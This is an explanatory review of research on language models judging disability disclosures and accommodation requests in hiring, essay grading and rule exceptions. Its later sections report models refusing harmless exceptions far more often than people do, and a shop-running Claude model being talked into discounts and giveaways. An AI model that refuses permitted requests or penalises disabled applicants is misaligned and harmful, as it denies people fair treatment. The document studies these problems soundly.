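Employers often ask about disability on a form separate from the CV, to monitor the diversity of their applicants. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens when a language model receives the answer. They wrote sets of three profiles with the same name, gender and race. In each set, one candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported none, and one answered "I do not want to answer." The prompt described the candidates as similar in qualifications, education and experience, and told the model to select only one.

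The test covered five small or inexpensive models and 16 occupations, including cashier, forest technician, paralegal, software developer and financial manager. The researchers chose occupational categories in which the employment rates of disabled and nondisabled people differ by less than 2%. They shuffled the order of the profiles and averaged the results over three wordings of the prompt. Every model selected the candidate without a disability most often, and the selections were not balanced in any occupation.

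Kamruzzaman and Kim plot the selection rates but don't give the numbers. The rates can be estimated from their chi-squared statistics, which measure how far the choices depart from an even split. For N choices among three options with shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, the statistic equals N × (3(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²) − 1). The estimates below assume that each model made about 102,000 choices, the experiment's reported sample size.

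| Model | Chi-squared statistic | Estimated share of choices going to the candidate with no disability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 128,000 | about 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99,700 | 78–80% |
| Mistral-7B | 75,400 | 70–74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 69,400 | 67–72% |
| Gemma2-9B | 46,700 | 49–65% |

A model with no preference would have chosen each candidate a third of the time.

The candidate who declined to answer also lost to the one who reported no disability. When a form asks about disability, declining to answer can be evidence of one. Suppose 20% of applicants are disabled, and half of them decline to answer, as do 10% of the other applicants. Of every 100 applicants, 10 disabled and 8 nondisabled people would decline, so more than half of those who declined would be disabled. A screener that penalized disability and picked up this pattern would rank candidates who declined to answer below those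 who reported no disability and above those who reported one. Llama and Mistral produced that order.

GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate who declined to answer the disability question less often than the one who disclosed a disability. A guess that the silent candidate was disabled can't explain this, because at worst it would put the two candidates level. Perhaps the model penalized withholding information, or gave some credit for openness or diversity. Applicants therefore can't rely on one rule for all models, since leaving the question blank would help with some and hurt with others.

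These results apply to candidates who don't answer a direct question. In an ordinary cover letter, nobody mentions having no disability, so saying nothing doesn't set a candidate apart. Kamruzzaman and Kim compared disclosure with an explicit statement of having no disability, so part of the gap may reflect a benefit from that statement rather than a penalty for disclosure. Mistral's explanation for one choice was that the candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations" and was probably more confident as a result.

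None of the candidates had asked for an accommodation, but Kamruzzaman and Kim report that the models' explanations often equated having a disability with needing one. As with human employers, the penalty may therefore already include the expected cost of an accommodation. An actual request could increase the penalty by confirming that expectation, or reduce it by showing that the candidate needs only something inexpensive, such as captions.

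### Harmful wording and poorer answers

Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, looked at the same assumptions in text written by models. They had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.1, write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. The 2,820 conversations covered candidates who were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, with varying gender, nationality and caste, plus a baseline candidate with none of these details. The researchers checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm, such as treating the candidate as less capable or valuing them mainly as a symbol of diversity. A language model did most of the labeling, after the team compared its labels with those of human annotators on 160 conversations.

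At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of the baseline ones. In one category of harm, the managers assume without evidence that the candidate needs help. In a conversation written by Llama, for example, they propose giving a candidate "assistive technology and a dedicated assistant." A dedicated assistant would cost far more than most accommodations that workers request.

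Wording of this kind does not show that a candidate would score lower. Phutane and colleagues did not measure whether the candidates got the jobs, and several of their categories of harm cover praise. Calling autistic people exceptionally good at spotting patterns counts as a harm because it reduces a person to a stereotype, but it could easily lead to a job offer. The prompt also emphasized the candidate's identity, which encouraged the managers to discuss it. The measure found harm in 26 of 60 conversations about a candidate with no stated disability, so it is sensitive enough to pick up a lot of ordinary talk about hiring.

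In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) measured the quality of the answers people get from AI models, a subject further from hiring. They asked 21 models 234 everyday questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, then asked each question again with one of nine types of disability added. For example, "How can parents support children's education at home?" became a question about children with vision impairments.

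Depending on the model, between 23% and 57% of the answers to the disability versions scored at least 5% lower for quality, as judged by another language model. Some mistakes were basic, such as recommending a screen reader to someone with a hearing impairment. Between 50% and 62% of the answers were more negative in tone. That range is hard to interpret because nearly half of all answers would be more negative if tone varied at random, and the headline results don't include how many became more positive. However, Panda and colleagues found statistically significant differences in average scores when they compared the two sets directly.

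*AccessEval* provides no evidence that a screener would reject anyone, and its authors say that decision-making is outside its scope. The factual errors are more relevant to software that evaluates requests, like the tool the Labor Department is considering. A model that confuses the needs of deaf and blind people could give bad advice on a request without prejudice against the person who made it.

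### Would any extra text have done the same?

In the GPT-4 experiment, the CV with the disclosure was also longer than the plain one and differed in other content. A request also adds text, which is unrelated to the applicant's qualifications. Perhaps models mark down anything off-topic, in which case a sentence about parking would lower the score as much as a sentence about captions.

A test by Glazko and colleagues counts against this explanation. They removed the disability from the four extra entries or replaced it with a reference to Seattle or athletics, then repeated the ranking ten times for each version. GPT-4 put the longer CV first in 10 of 10 trials with no theme, 7 of 10 with Seattle and 6 of 10 with athletics. Some of the remaining trials were ties, which never occurred when the entries named a disability. Neither the extra length nor an award for sport, which is irrelevant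 to computer science, therefore hurt the CV.

The athletics award is the toughest comparison for the claim of disability bias. Compared with its 6 of 10, the results for autism (0 of 10) and deafness (1 of 10) are still unlikely to be due to chance (one-tailed Fisher's exact tests, p ≈ 0.005 and 0.03). The results for depression and cerebral palsy, at 2 of 10 each, are less certain (p ≈ 0.08). The check also used a later version of GPT-4, so some of the difference could come from OpenAI's update to the model.

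A larger experiment on other models also found that extra text tends to help. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), which studied ethnic and cultural background rather than disability, compared the same résumés with and without a paragraph about community activities and interests. When nine openly available models had to pick one résumé from each pair, they chose the one with the paragraph about 59% to 65% of the time, depending on the background it suggested. The paragraph helped most when it did not suggest any particular background.

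These additions all presented the candidate in a good light, even when they were irrelevant to the job. A request for captions or a later interview doesn't do that. The closest evidence on merely off-topic text comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models reason. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They picked eight combinations of résumé and prompt on which its answers varied, with an average of 46% in favor of an interview.

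To find out which sentences in the model's reasoning affected its decision, the researchers generated hundreds of lines of reasoning per résumé and restarted each one from every sentence. They measured a sentence's effect as the change in the chance of a yes from just before the model wrote it to just after, then averaged this over groups of similar sentences. Sentences saying that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. Sentences noting another candidate's wish to work with children and in education lowered it by 2.3 points. Sentences restating that the question was only whether to interview the person raised it the most, by 7.5 points.

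If irrelevant facts have this effect, a request could hurt an applicant just by giving the model something else to write about. But the bilingual sentence had the most negative effect of roughly 250 groups of sentences, so chance probably exaggerated its effect. Even "Okay, let's see" shifted the outcome by −1.6 to +2.0 points, depending on the résumé. The experiment also varied the model's reasoning and left both languages on the résumé every time, so it doesn't show that deleting them from the résumé would have helped the candidate.

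The study by Macar and colleagues also gives a reason not to take a model's explanations at face value. Qwen3-8B treated Black women and white men with the same résumé differently, although models almost never mention race or gender in such reasoning. The mix of other sentences the model wrote, such as remarks about seniority or skills, could account for 77.5% of the difference on average. A model could penalize a request in the same way, by writing about a candidate's weak points more often without ever mentioning the request.

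Small models can also change their decisions when a résumé's presentation changes but its facts do not. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates without changing the facts. Some versions added repetitive summaries, and others turned bullet points into paragraphs or imitated the errors that occur when software extracts text from a file. Six models scored each résumé separately. Depending on the model, the rewriting changed the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates, counting ties that became wins.

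The changes went in both directions, so they don't amount to a penalty for longer text. But they mean that comparing a few résumés with and without a request would prove very little, because any change in wording might have lowered the score. Researchers would need many résumés, including some with an equally long but harmless request as a control.

### Slight preferences and forced choices

A test that makes a model choose between near-identical candidates can make a tiny preference look overwhelming. Suppose a model takes 0.1 points off a candidate's score for a disability, and candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Against an otherwise identical candidate, the disabled candidate loses every time. Against a randomly chosen rival, the same candidate's chance of winning falls only from 50% to about 49.4%.

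Chen and Xiao showed that the rules of a comparison can greatly affect its result. When they forbade ties, candidates whose résumés suggested a minority background appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of those with an Anglo background, lower than the 0.44 for wheelchair users in Québec. When they allowed ties, the gap disappeared, and seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the average difference between backgrounds was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

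This objection applies fully to Kamruzzaman and Kim, who described three candidates as equally qualified and made the model select one, so the answer about disability was almost the only basis for a choice. An 86% selection rate therefore shows that Qwen's preference was consistent, but not that it was strong. The preference was probably real, since random variation wouldn't favor the same answer in five models and 16 occupations. Even a small preference can do harm. An employer that interviews the top ten of 500 applicants may have dozens of near-equals around the cutoff, and a small preference could decide which of them get interviews.

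The GPT-4 results are less vulnerable because the model could declare a tie. The prompt asked for a ranking but didn't rule out ties, and GPT-4 declared one in 7 of 10 trials when the two CVs were identical. It still almost always preferred the plain CV to the ones that mentioned autism or deafness.

To judge how much disclosure lowers a candidate's score, researchers need to compare its effect with that of something familiar, such as another year of education. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), an audit of 29 models, made such a comparison and found a disability penalty much smaller than the one among human employers.

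### Requests for remote work and shorter hours

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), a study of freelance hiring, comes closest to testing requests. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate fictional software developers for fictional projects. They created 10,800 profiles by combining every value of every detail, including skills, experience, price, reputation and preferred working arrangements, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. The model rated the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale, so half a point corresponds to five percentage points. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could isolate the effect of each.

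| Detail of the profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project required | −2.25 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Preference for remote work when the project was on-site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Preference for part-time work | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Wanting to work remotely on an on-site project therefore counted against a developer more than knowing a slightly different programming framework. Wanting fewer hours hardly counted against them, and the model's explanations described schedules as negotiable. Shinall's human participants were similarly concerned about presence in the workplace.

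None of the profiles disclosed a disability, so these figures come close to the effect of a request from a nondisabled applicant. But a preference listed in a profile is milder than a request for an exception, and it comes without a reason. The model was estimating the chance of being hired, and a client who wants someone on-site has an obvious reason to prefer a developer willing to come in, so the half-point loss is not a spillover penalty. The result still points to a risk for disabled applicants who need remote work as an accommodation, because a screener could lower their ranking for the mismatch before anyone at the company considered whether it could accommodate them.

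Hoffmann and colleagues also had the model compare profiles side by side, and gender, ethnicity and education had more influence than when it scored each profile separately. An employer that asks for a ranked list may therefore get more bias from the same model than one that asks for individual scores. The study covered one model, with prompts in French, and did not test leave or adjustments to the interview.

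Newer research has done little to fill these gaps. Disability bias in AI hiring "remains underexamined," according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) tested whether indirect demographic information biased a screener's decisions, using 210 résumés with controlled differences in qualifications. It did not test what happens when an applicant makes a request. *HireWatch* (November 2026) had 18 models choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200 and checked the choices against federal employment law, including the ADA. This is relevant to whether an AI-planned interview would press applicants to disclose a disability, but not to how a screener would score them afterward.

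In their review of earlier work, Glazko and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis by Kassir and colleagues of data on 400,000 people who had taken an interactive hiring assessment. Kassir's team compared candidates who had used accommodations for colorblindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with those who had not, and concluded that the measures taken to prevent unequal results were effective. This is encouraging, but the scoring models were designed to limit such differences, and a general-purpose chatbot reading cover letters may have no comparable safeguard. The comparison also does not separate the effects of having a disability, asking for an accommodation and receiving one, so a well-designed accommodation could raise a candidate's score enough to hide a penalty for having asked.

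## AI graders: indirect evidence from essays, feedback and writing style

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI grader marks the same work differently when it comes with an extension request or an accommodation note. In the closest studies of AI graders, researchers told the model something else about the student or changed the style of the writing. Psychologists have tested such requests on human judges, who did not mark anyone down for asking.

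### People who judged work after a request for more time

In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask (for More Time)*, Yoon, Donnelly and Whillans (2018) gave online workers two minutes to describe the events in a picture and let them ask for one more minute. Other participants, acting as managers, rated each worker's competence from 1 to 7. What the managers were told did not depend on what the workers had done, so some managers wrongly believed that a worker had asked for more time.

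| | Manager heard nothing about a request | Manager heard that the worker had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Worker had not asked | 4.06 | 4.01 |
| Worker had asked | 4.36 | 4.41 |

Telling graders about a request made no detectable difference to their ratings (p = .936). The roughly 1,400 ratings rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.15 points. Workers who had actually asked got higher ratings, probably because the extra minute let them write more.

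The request therefore had about zero effect for people who disclosed no disability. This result may not apply to students asking for extensions, because the request was for only one minute and gave no reason. The managers also saw a third party's rating of the work, according to a summary of the published study written by Irrational Labs, a behavioral design firm. That rating left less room for the request to sway them.

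People judge work more harshly when they are told it is late. University of Toronto's *Missing a deadline has a bigger impact than you might think* describes 18 studies by David Fang and Sam Maglio, in which people rated identical flyers, business proposals and other work after hearing that it was early, on time or late. They rated late work about as harshly as work with a real fault, such as missing the word count. Warning the manager in advance did not help, but people were less harsh when the cause was outside the person's control, such as jury duty. At a high school in China, students gave lower grades to art labeled with a late submission date, even though the researchers had told them to ignore everything but the art.

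A student with an approved extension has asked for extra time but is not late. Many records don't clearly separate the two. If a grader reads "submitted three days after the deadline, extension approved" and lowers the mark, the cause could be the submission date or the request.

### Feedback on the same essay after a disability label

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is the AI experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of an accommodation note. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 3) were prompted to comment, in the role of an English teacher, on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars. In one condition the prompt did not describe the student, and in another it added the sentence "The student has a learning disability designation."

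With the label, the models' comments contained more words like "great," "let's," "easier" and "shorter," and fewer like "reasoning," "analysis" and "argument." A typical one praised the opening and suggested splitting a long sentence in two. Without the label, the models more often described a word as vague or prompted the student to develop a point.

To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words most typical of the feedback on labeled students. Excluding common words and words about the essay topic, these made up 3.3% of the feedback without the label and about 6.6% with it. Some increase was guaranteed because the words were chosen for being more common in the labeled feedback, so the doubling shows the size of the shift but isn't separate evidence that it happened. Unlike most grading prompts, the prompt also invited the models to use any information they had about the student,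 by asking for comments that would "best address the student's needs."

The models gave no marks, and softer feedback does not imply a lower mark. A model that softens its comments might also score more leniently. But the experiment does show that one sentence about a student can change a model's feedback on the same essay, so an accommodation note might also influence an AI grader.

Softer feedback can still lower a student's marks later. Tan and Phalen told Fox News that positive feedback is not necessarily good feedback, and that students who get less substantive criticism lose a chance to improve. A student who gets comments only on sentence length may leave a weak argument in the final draft, and then get a low mark from a grader that has no information about the disability.

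The experiment also tested two labels that a model could associate with a request for more time that doesn't mention a disability. Comments became brief and corrective when the prompt described the student as not meeting academic standards, but enthusiastic when it described the student as unmotivated. Even the direction of any change in tone after such a request is therefore hard to predict.

A chatbot's sympathy for students also doesn't show whether it would penalize them. *Attributional patterns toward students with and without learning disabilities* (2025), which also involved no marks, had four chatbots rate eight descriptions of students ten times each. The chatbots expressed more sympathy and less frustration toward students with learning disabilities than trainee teachers in Australia and China did, and had lower expectations of future failure. Yet two of the four, ChatGPT-3.5 and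 Gemini, rated the feedback they would give more negatively than the trainees did.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which is mainly about how accurately models score short answers, includes an example in which a racial label appears to change a score. ChatGPT gave identical work 1 point out of 2 when the student was labeled "White" and 0 when the student was labeled "Black". The difference could be due to chance, since chatbots often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and a single example can't show how often labels change scores.

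### Writing style with the content held fixed

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether writing style affects the marks AI models give. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in math, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, adding grammar errors, switching to slang, or imitating a non-native speaker's phrasing, while trying to keep the content the same. Two openly available models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language.

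Both models lowered the essay marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Average points lost, Llama | Average points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In math and programming, scores changed by an average of only about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The only statistically significant result in those subjects was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points from math answers with non-native phrasing.

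Some of the score loss on essays may be fair, because an argument rewritten in slang can lose precision. Jadhav and colleagues wrote the answers, the rewritten versions and the reference scores themselves, and no one outside the team checked that the essays were still equally good. Twenty invented essays are also a small sample of how students write.

These results are hard to apply to requests because a request differs from writing style. Students don't write the way they do to send a signal, and their style is present in every sentence the grader reads. A request is deliberate and usually appears in a separate note, which a model might disregard more easily, or it might have more influence because it is explicit. This experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

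The failure of the instructions is more useful, because a school that attaches accommodation notes to essays and tells the model to ignore them is relying on the same kind of instruction. The contrast between subjects also suggests looking for a request effect especially in essay grading, since irrelevant information has more room to influence a judgment about an argument's quality than a check of whether x = 4.

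The only evidence on somewhat newer models is informal. In the Wondering About AI blog post *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades*, a parent rewrote one mediocre essay with errors typical of people who learned English as a second language, keeping the argument the same. Four OpenAI models graded it repeatedly with a rubric that scores organization, evidence and language conventions separately. The errors should have lowered only the conventions score, but GPT-4o also took off 0.45 points for organization and 0.65 for evidence, each out of 4. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-5.2 lowered only the conventions score. Since GPT-4o-mini is an older and cheaper model, this isn't clear evidence that newer models are fairer, and one essay couldn't settle that anyway. But separate scores are a good way to detect whether a penalty affects unrelated criteria, and a note about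 an extension shouldn't change any of them.

### What a grader can pick up from the essay alone

An essay can reveal something about its writer even without a note. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 5,592 essays covering six topics, 561 of them by non-native speakers of English. The essays came from a collection of more than 25,000 by American students. In one session GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native speaker, and in a separate session it scored the essay from 1 to 6. The researchers compared its scores with those of trained human raters.

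GPT-4o gave a definite answer about language background for nearly every essay and was correct about 82% of the time, but always answering "native" would have been correct about 90% of the time. When GPT-4o guessed correctly, its scores were an average of 0.21 points further from the human scores for non-native writers than for native writers. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, its scores were 0.04 points closer to the human scores for non-native writers than for native writers.

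The results don't establish that GPT-4o recognized non-native students when scoring their essays, or that it marked them down. Yang and colleagues report larger scoring errors but don't state whether the scores were too high or too low. The model's guess also played no part in the scoring session. Essays that are easy to identify as non-native probably contain the most unusual English, which may be harder to score whether or not the model takes the writer's background into account. The pattern was statistically significant in only three of the six topics and reversed in a fourth.

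When a disability affects a student's writing, leaving out the accommodation note doesn't hide every effect of the disability from the grader. Earlier studies of specialized essay scorers, which are trained on human marks and receive no such notes, found modest problems at most. In *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students*, which included test takers with learning disabilities or ADHD, human and machine scores were similar on average. Kwako and Ormerod (2024) checked another scorer for differences by disability, race, gender and other characteristics, and found that it slightly enlarged gaps already present in human scores.

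### Keeping the request away from the grader

Schools can handle extensions without telling the grader, so they don't have to wait for a direct test. UC Berkeley's *Flextensions* describes a tool that several of the university's large computing and data science courses use. A student fills in a short online form with the assignment, the number of days and a brief reason. If the extension is shorter than a limit set by the instructor, such as two days, the software approves it, emails the student and extends the deadline in Gradescope, the system that collects the work. It also automatically processes requests related to disability accommodations. Longer requests go to the course staff, who may ask for an email or a meeting to find out whether the student is struggling. About 90% of requests are quick and one-time.

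Most approvals therefore depend on a fixed limit and don't require anyone to judge whether the student's reason is good enough. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), by contrast, models play officers ruling on grade appeals.

UC Berkeley presents the tool as a way to reduce stress and paperwork, not to prevent biased marking, but the same arrangement can rule out a spillover penalty if the request never reaches the grader. Suppose the grader receives only the essay, x, and gives it the score g(x). For the same essay, the request effect is S(d, 1) − S(d, 0) = g(x) − g(x) = 0. This is true even if the grader is biased against people who ask, because it receives no information about who they are. A chatbot's marks may still vary from run to run, but not because of the request.

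The guarantee fails if the information leaks to the grader. A "late" flag on the submission would leak it, so changing the student's deadline in the system is safer than recording the work as late and excusing it afterward. The information also leaks if a teacher has a chatbot draft a reply to an extension request and then pastes the student's essay into the same conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study in graduate software engineering courses, found that earlier exchanges in a session can bias a model's grades, and recommends a separate session for each submission.

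Graders can also learn about requests through people. At Berkeley, requests for longer extensions go to course staff, who in a small class may also do the marking. Inside Higher Ed reports a proposal, from research on deadline extensions, that people send requests in writing to someone other than their direct supervisor, which might also encourage more people to ask. In a version of the picture experiment that Irrational Labs describes, 32.9% of workers asked for more time when their supervisor would not find out, compared with 22.6% when the supervisor would.

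Berkeley has used the system only in courses where software marks most assignments against set answers. For other work, the number of extensions depends on how much late marking the staff can take on. An AI essay grader would ease that limit because it can mark late essays at any hour. However, irrelevant information seems more likely to affect the mark on an essay than on other kinds of work.

Separation is hardest when an accommodation changes the marking, such as when a dyslexic student should not lose points for spelling. The grader then needs different instructions for that student and could guess the reason from them, and the Llama and Qwen results suggest that a model may deduct the points anyway. Correcting the spelling before the essay reaches the grader would avoid both problems, if the assignment isn't meant to test spelling.

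## The view that models refuse exceptions to everyone: tests of AI approvers

If an AI approver refuses almost every request for an exception, people who ask will often fare badly even if it doesn't penalize them for asking or for having a disability. A student who is refused an extension is worse off than students who never needed more time, but no worse off than if she had not asked, as long as the refusal affects nothing else. The best-known experiment on AI approvers fits this explanation, but in other tests models grant requests freely, especially when they have no firm rule to enforce.

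### Ten rules and 60 cases

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wrote ten short scenarios in which the reader decides whether to make an exception to a rule. In one, a professor has ruled out extensions, and a student hands in the final paper late after taking "12pm" to mean midnight. In another, a university requires an SAT score of at least 1000, and an otherwise outstanding applicant scored lower after falling ill on test day, which a doctor's note confirms. The rest concern bank loans, food stamps, airline tickets, shirt returns, pizza deliveries, an executive's phone calls, a red light and the price of flour for a friend's cake. Each scenario had six levels of severity, making 60 cases. The student's paper, for example, was between half an hour and ten and a half hours late.

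In December 2024 the researchers gave the scenarios to 303 American adults online. Each person saw every scenario once, at a random level, so about 50 people judged each case. They answered yes or no and explained their answers. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google answered the same questions.

In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. Most participants (72.7%) would process the return, generally because the damage wasn't the customer's fault. The models refused in the vast majority of their answers. The explanation from OpenAI's o1 was that the shirt "is not being presented in its original condition." That is true, but the rule presumably exists to stop people from returning shirts they have damaged themselves.

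In the food stamps scenario, a family can get same-day help only if its gross monthly income is $150 or less. Otherwise, benefits can take up to 45 days to arrive. When the family's income was $151, 79.1% of participants would provide the food stamps immediately. The majority's answer isn't necessarily correct, because a real caseworker might have no authority to do this. The participants were also members of the public, and DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the rules more closely.

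Most people (90.6%) refused to send a pizza to an address 15 miles beyond the delivery area, but 59.6% would send one a hundredth of a mile beyond it. The models' refusal rates mostly stayed high however small the violation was. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 cases, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Those counts measure how widespread the difference was, not how large. For example, a model that refused every distant pizza delivery would differ from the participants by only 9.4 percentage points. The average distance between a model's refusal rate and the participants' rate is more informative. It was 42.6 points for GPT-4o and 37.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

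For most models, the researchers set the *temperature* (which controls how random the answers are) to zero, and this probably exaggerates these gaps. At that setting, a model that would otherwise refuse a request 60% of the time will refuse it almost every time, so repeating the question adds little evidence. But models that the researchers later tuned to be more flexible refused only 54% to 62% of requests at the same setting, so the temperature can't explain all of the strictness.

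Nobody in the ten scenarios mentions a disability, and the models decided only whether to grant each request, without rating the person on anything else. The experiment therefore measured refusal rates but could not have detected a status effect or a spillover penalty. It also stated each rule without a procedure for exceptions, which many real policies have. *PolicyBank* (2026), a study of AI agents that work from written policies, attributes some apparent failures to policies that are incomplete or too restrictive. The shirt company's rule is a good example, since its writer seems to have overlooked shirts that arrive damaged.

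### Attempts to make the models more flexible

Telling the models to reason about ethics made little difference. When told to weigh consequences, GPT-4o still refused to pay $10.01 for flour because the friend, who had set a $10 limit, might be upset. When told to think about virtues, it refused again and called the extra cent a possible "minor breach of integrity." By contrast, 92.3% of the human participants would have bought the flour.

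Reasoning step by step slightly reduced GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the human refusal rates, from 45.3 to 40.6 points, but the model still differed significantly from people in 51 of the 60 cases.

Further training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on participants' answers to one scenario. They trained some copies only on the yes-or-no answers and others also on the participants' short explanations, such as "They received damaged goods."

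| Version of the model | GPT-4o, average distance from people | Gemini 2.5 Flash, average distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Tuned on yes or no alone | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Tuned on explanations | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Tuned on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

GPT-4o reached 15.9 points after training on only 50 explanations per scenario, while Gemini was trained on all 303. GPT-4o's earlier figure of 42.6 is not quite comparable, because it covers all ten scenarios and the 15.9 covers only five. OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the other five, including food stamps and university admissions. In the five that remained, the number of cases in which GPT-4o differed significantly from people fell from 29 of 30 to 18 of 30.

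In the most impressive result, shown in the last row of the table, a model tuned on flour prices also became more flexible about late papers and airline tickets. It could have done so just by approving more requests, so DiSorbo and colleagues also compared the models' refusal rates with the human rates after shuffling the severity levels into every other possible order. The rates matched more closely when the levels were in their true order, which means the tuned models had learned to treat small violations more leniently than large ones.

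This shows that tuning can change how strict a model is, but not that earlier tuning made the model strict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both gone through pretraining and post-training before the experiment, and the researchers didn't test either base model. The strictness could come from the policies and customer service scripts in the pretraining text, from later examples of assistants obeying instructions, or from both. Finding out would require giving the ten scenarios to base models and their post-trained versions.

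The study also quotes the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning leaves models "mortally terrified of exceptions." Karpathy seems to have meant errors in computer programs, since he went on to call exceptions part of a "healthy dev process," so the quote is probably not evidence that post-training makes models refuse people's requests for exceptions.

A better prompt may achieve some of the effect of tuning. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tested GPT-4o on 20 scenarios in which a rule conflicted with common sense. Without any special prompt, the model gave the answer Khan had chosen in advance in 16 scenarios. This rose to 19 when the prompt had it identify the purpose of the request, decide whether the rule was a firm limit or a guideline, and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. A difference of three scenarios could easily be luck.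 The high starting score is more surprising. How strict the same model appears must depend a good deal on which scenarios a researcher writes.

### Newer models, and models that give in

The exceptions experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it on later ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 18 configurations of newer models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, on 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most of these requests, the rule was unjust, was applied unfairly or came from someone without the authority to make it, or the user had a compelling reason to break it.

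The models declined 75.4% of those requests. When the rule was valid but the user had a compelling reason, such as urgency or systematic disadvantage, they helped only 22.7% of the time. Many of the requests called for information that other people could use to cause harm, but the models also declined 59.6% of the requests that did not. They often discussed the facts that undermined the rule but still declined.

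However, Pattison and colleagues deliberately left out users who wanted to challenge a rule by legitimate means, such as a complaint. A worker who requests an accommodation is using a legitimate procedure, and the approver has the authority to grant it. A model that won't help a tenant evade a landlord's rule might well waive the rule when answering the tenant's email on the landlord's behalf.

The newer models also differed widely. GPT-5.4 configurations helped with at most 10.8% of the requests involving a bad rule or a good excuse. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade good rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that wording matters more for some models than others. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost every time whether a rule said "must" or something weaker, while Grok and DeepSeek often stopped complying when the wording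 was weaker than a command. A college that writes "students should request extensions two days in advance" could therefore get a flexible or a rigid approver depending on the vendor.

Models can also give in to requests too easily. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, taking requests from employees over a chat system. Anthropic's first post on *Project Vend* reports that customers talked it into many discounts and that it gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, it said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

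Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company installed newer models and added an AI manager to impose discipline. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient financial treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice." If so, post-training made these models more lenient, the opposite of what the exceptions experiment might suggest.

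Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models used in the second phase, was also among the Claude models in the exceptions experiment. DiSorbo and colleagues stated a rule and asked for an immediate yes or no, whereas the shop's customers could argue, joke and come back the next day, and the shop's goals left room for discounts. Perhaps models give most weight to whatever is most prominent, which is the rule in a short test and the customer in a long conversation. No experiment has varied the two separately, but such a tendency would explain why the same family of models looked rigid in the experiment and too lenient in the shop.

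The strictness is less likely to come from poor comprehension of rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes tests with cases such as a visitor who wears brand-new shoes into an apartment where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. The visitor breaks the letter of the rule but not its purpose. Some models' judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule depended on both its letter and its purpose, as people's did. A model can therefore take a rule's purpose into account when judging a violation and still refuse an exception when it has to decide whether to grant one.

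### Choosing among people who ask

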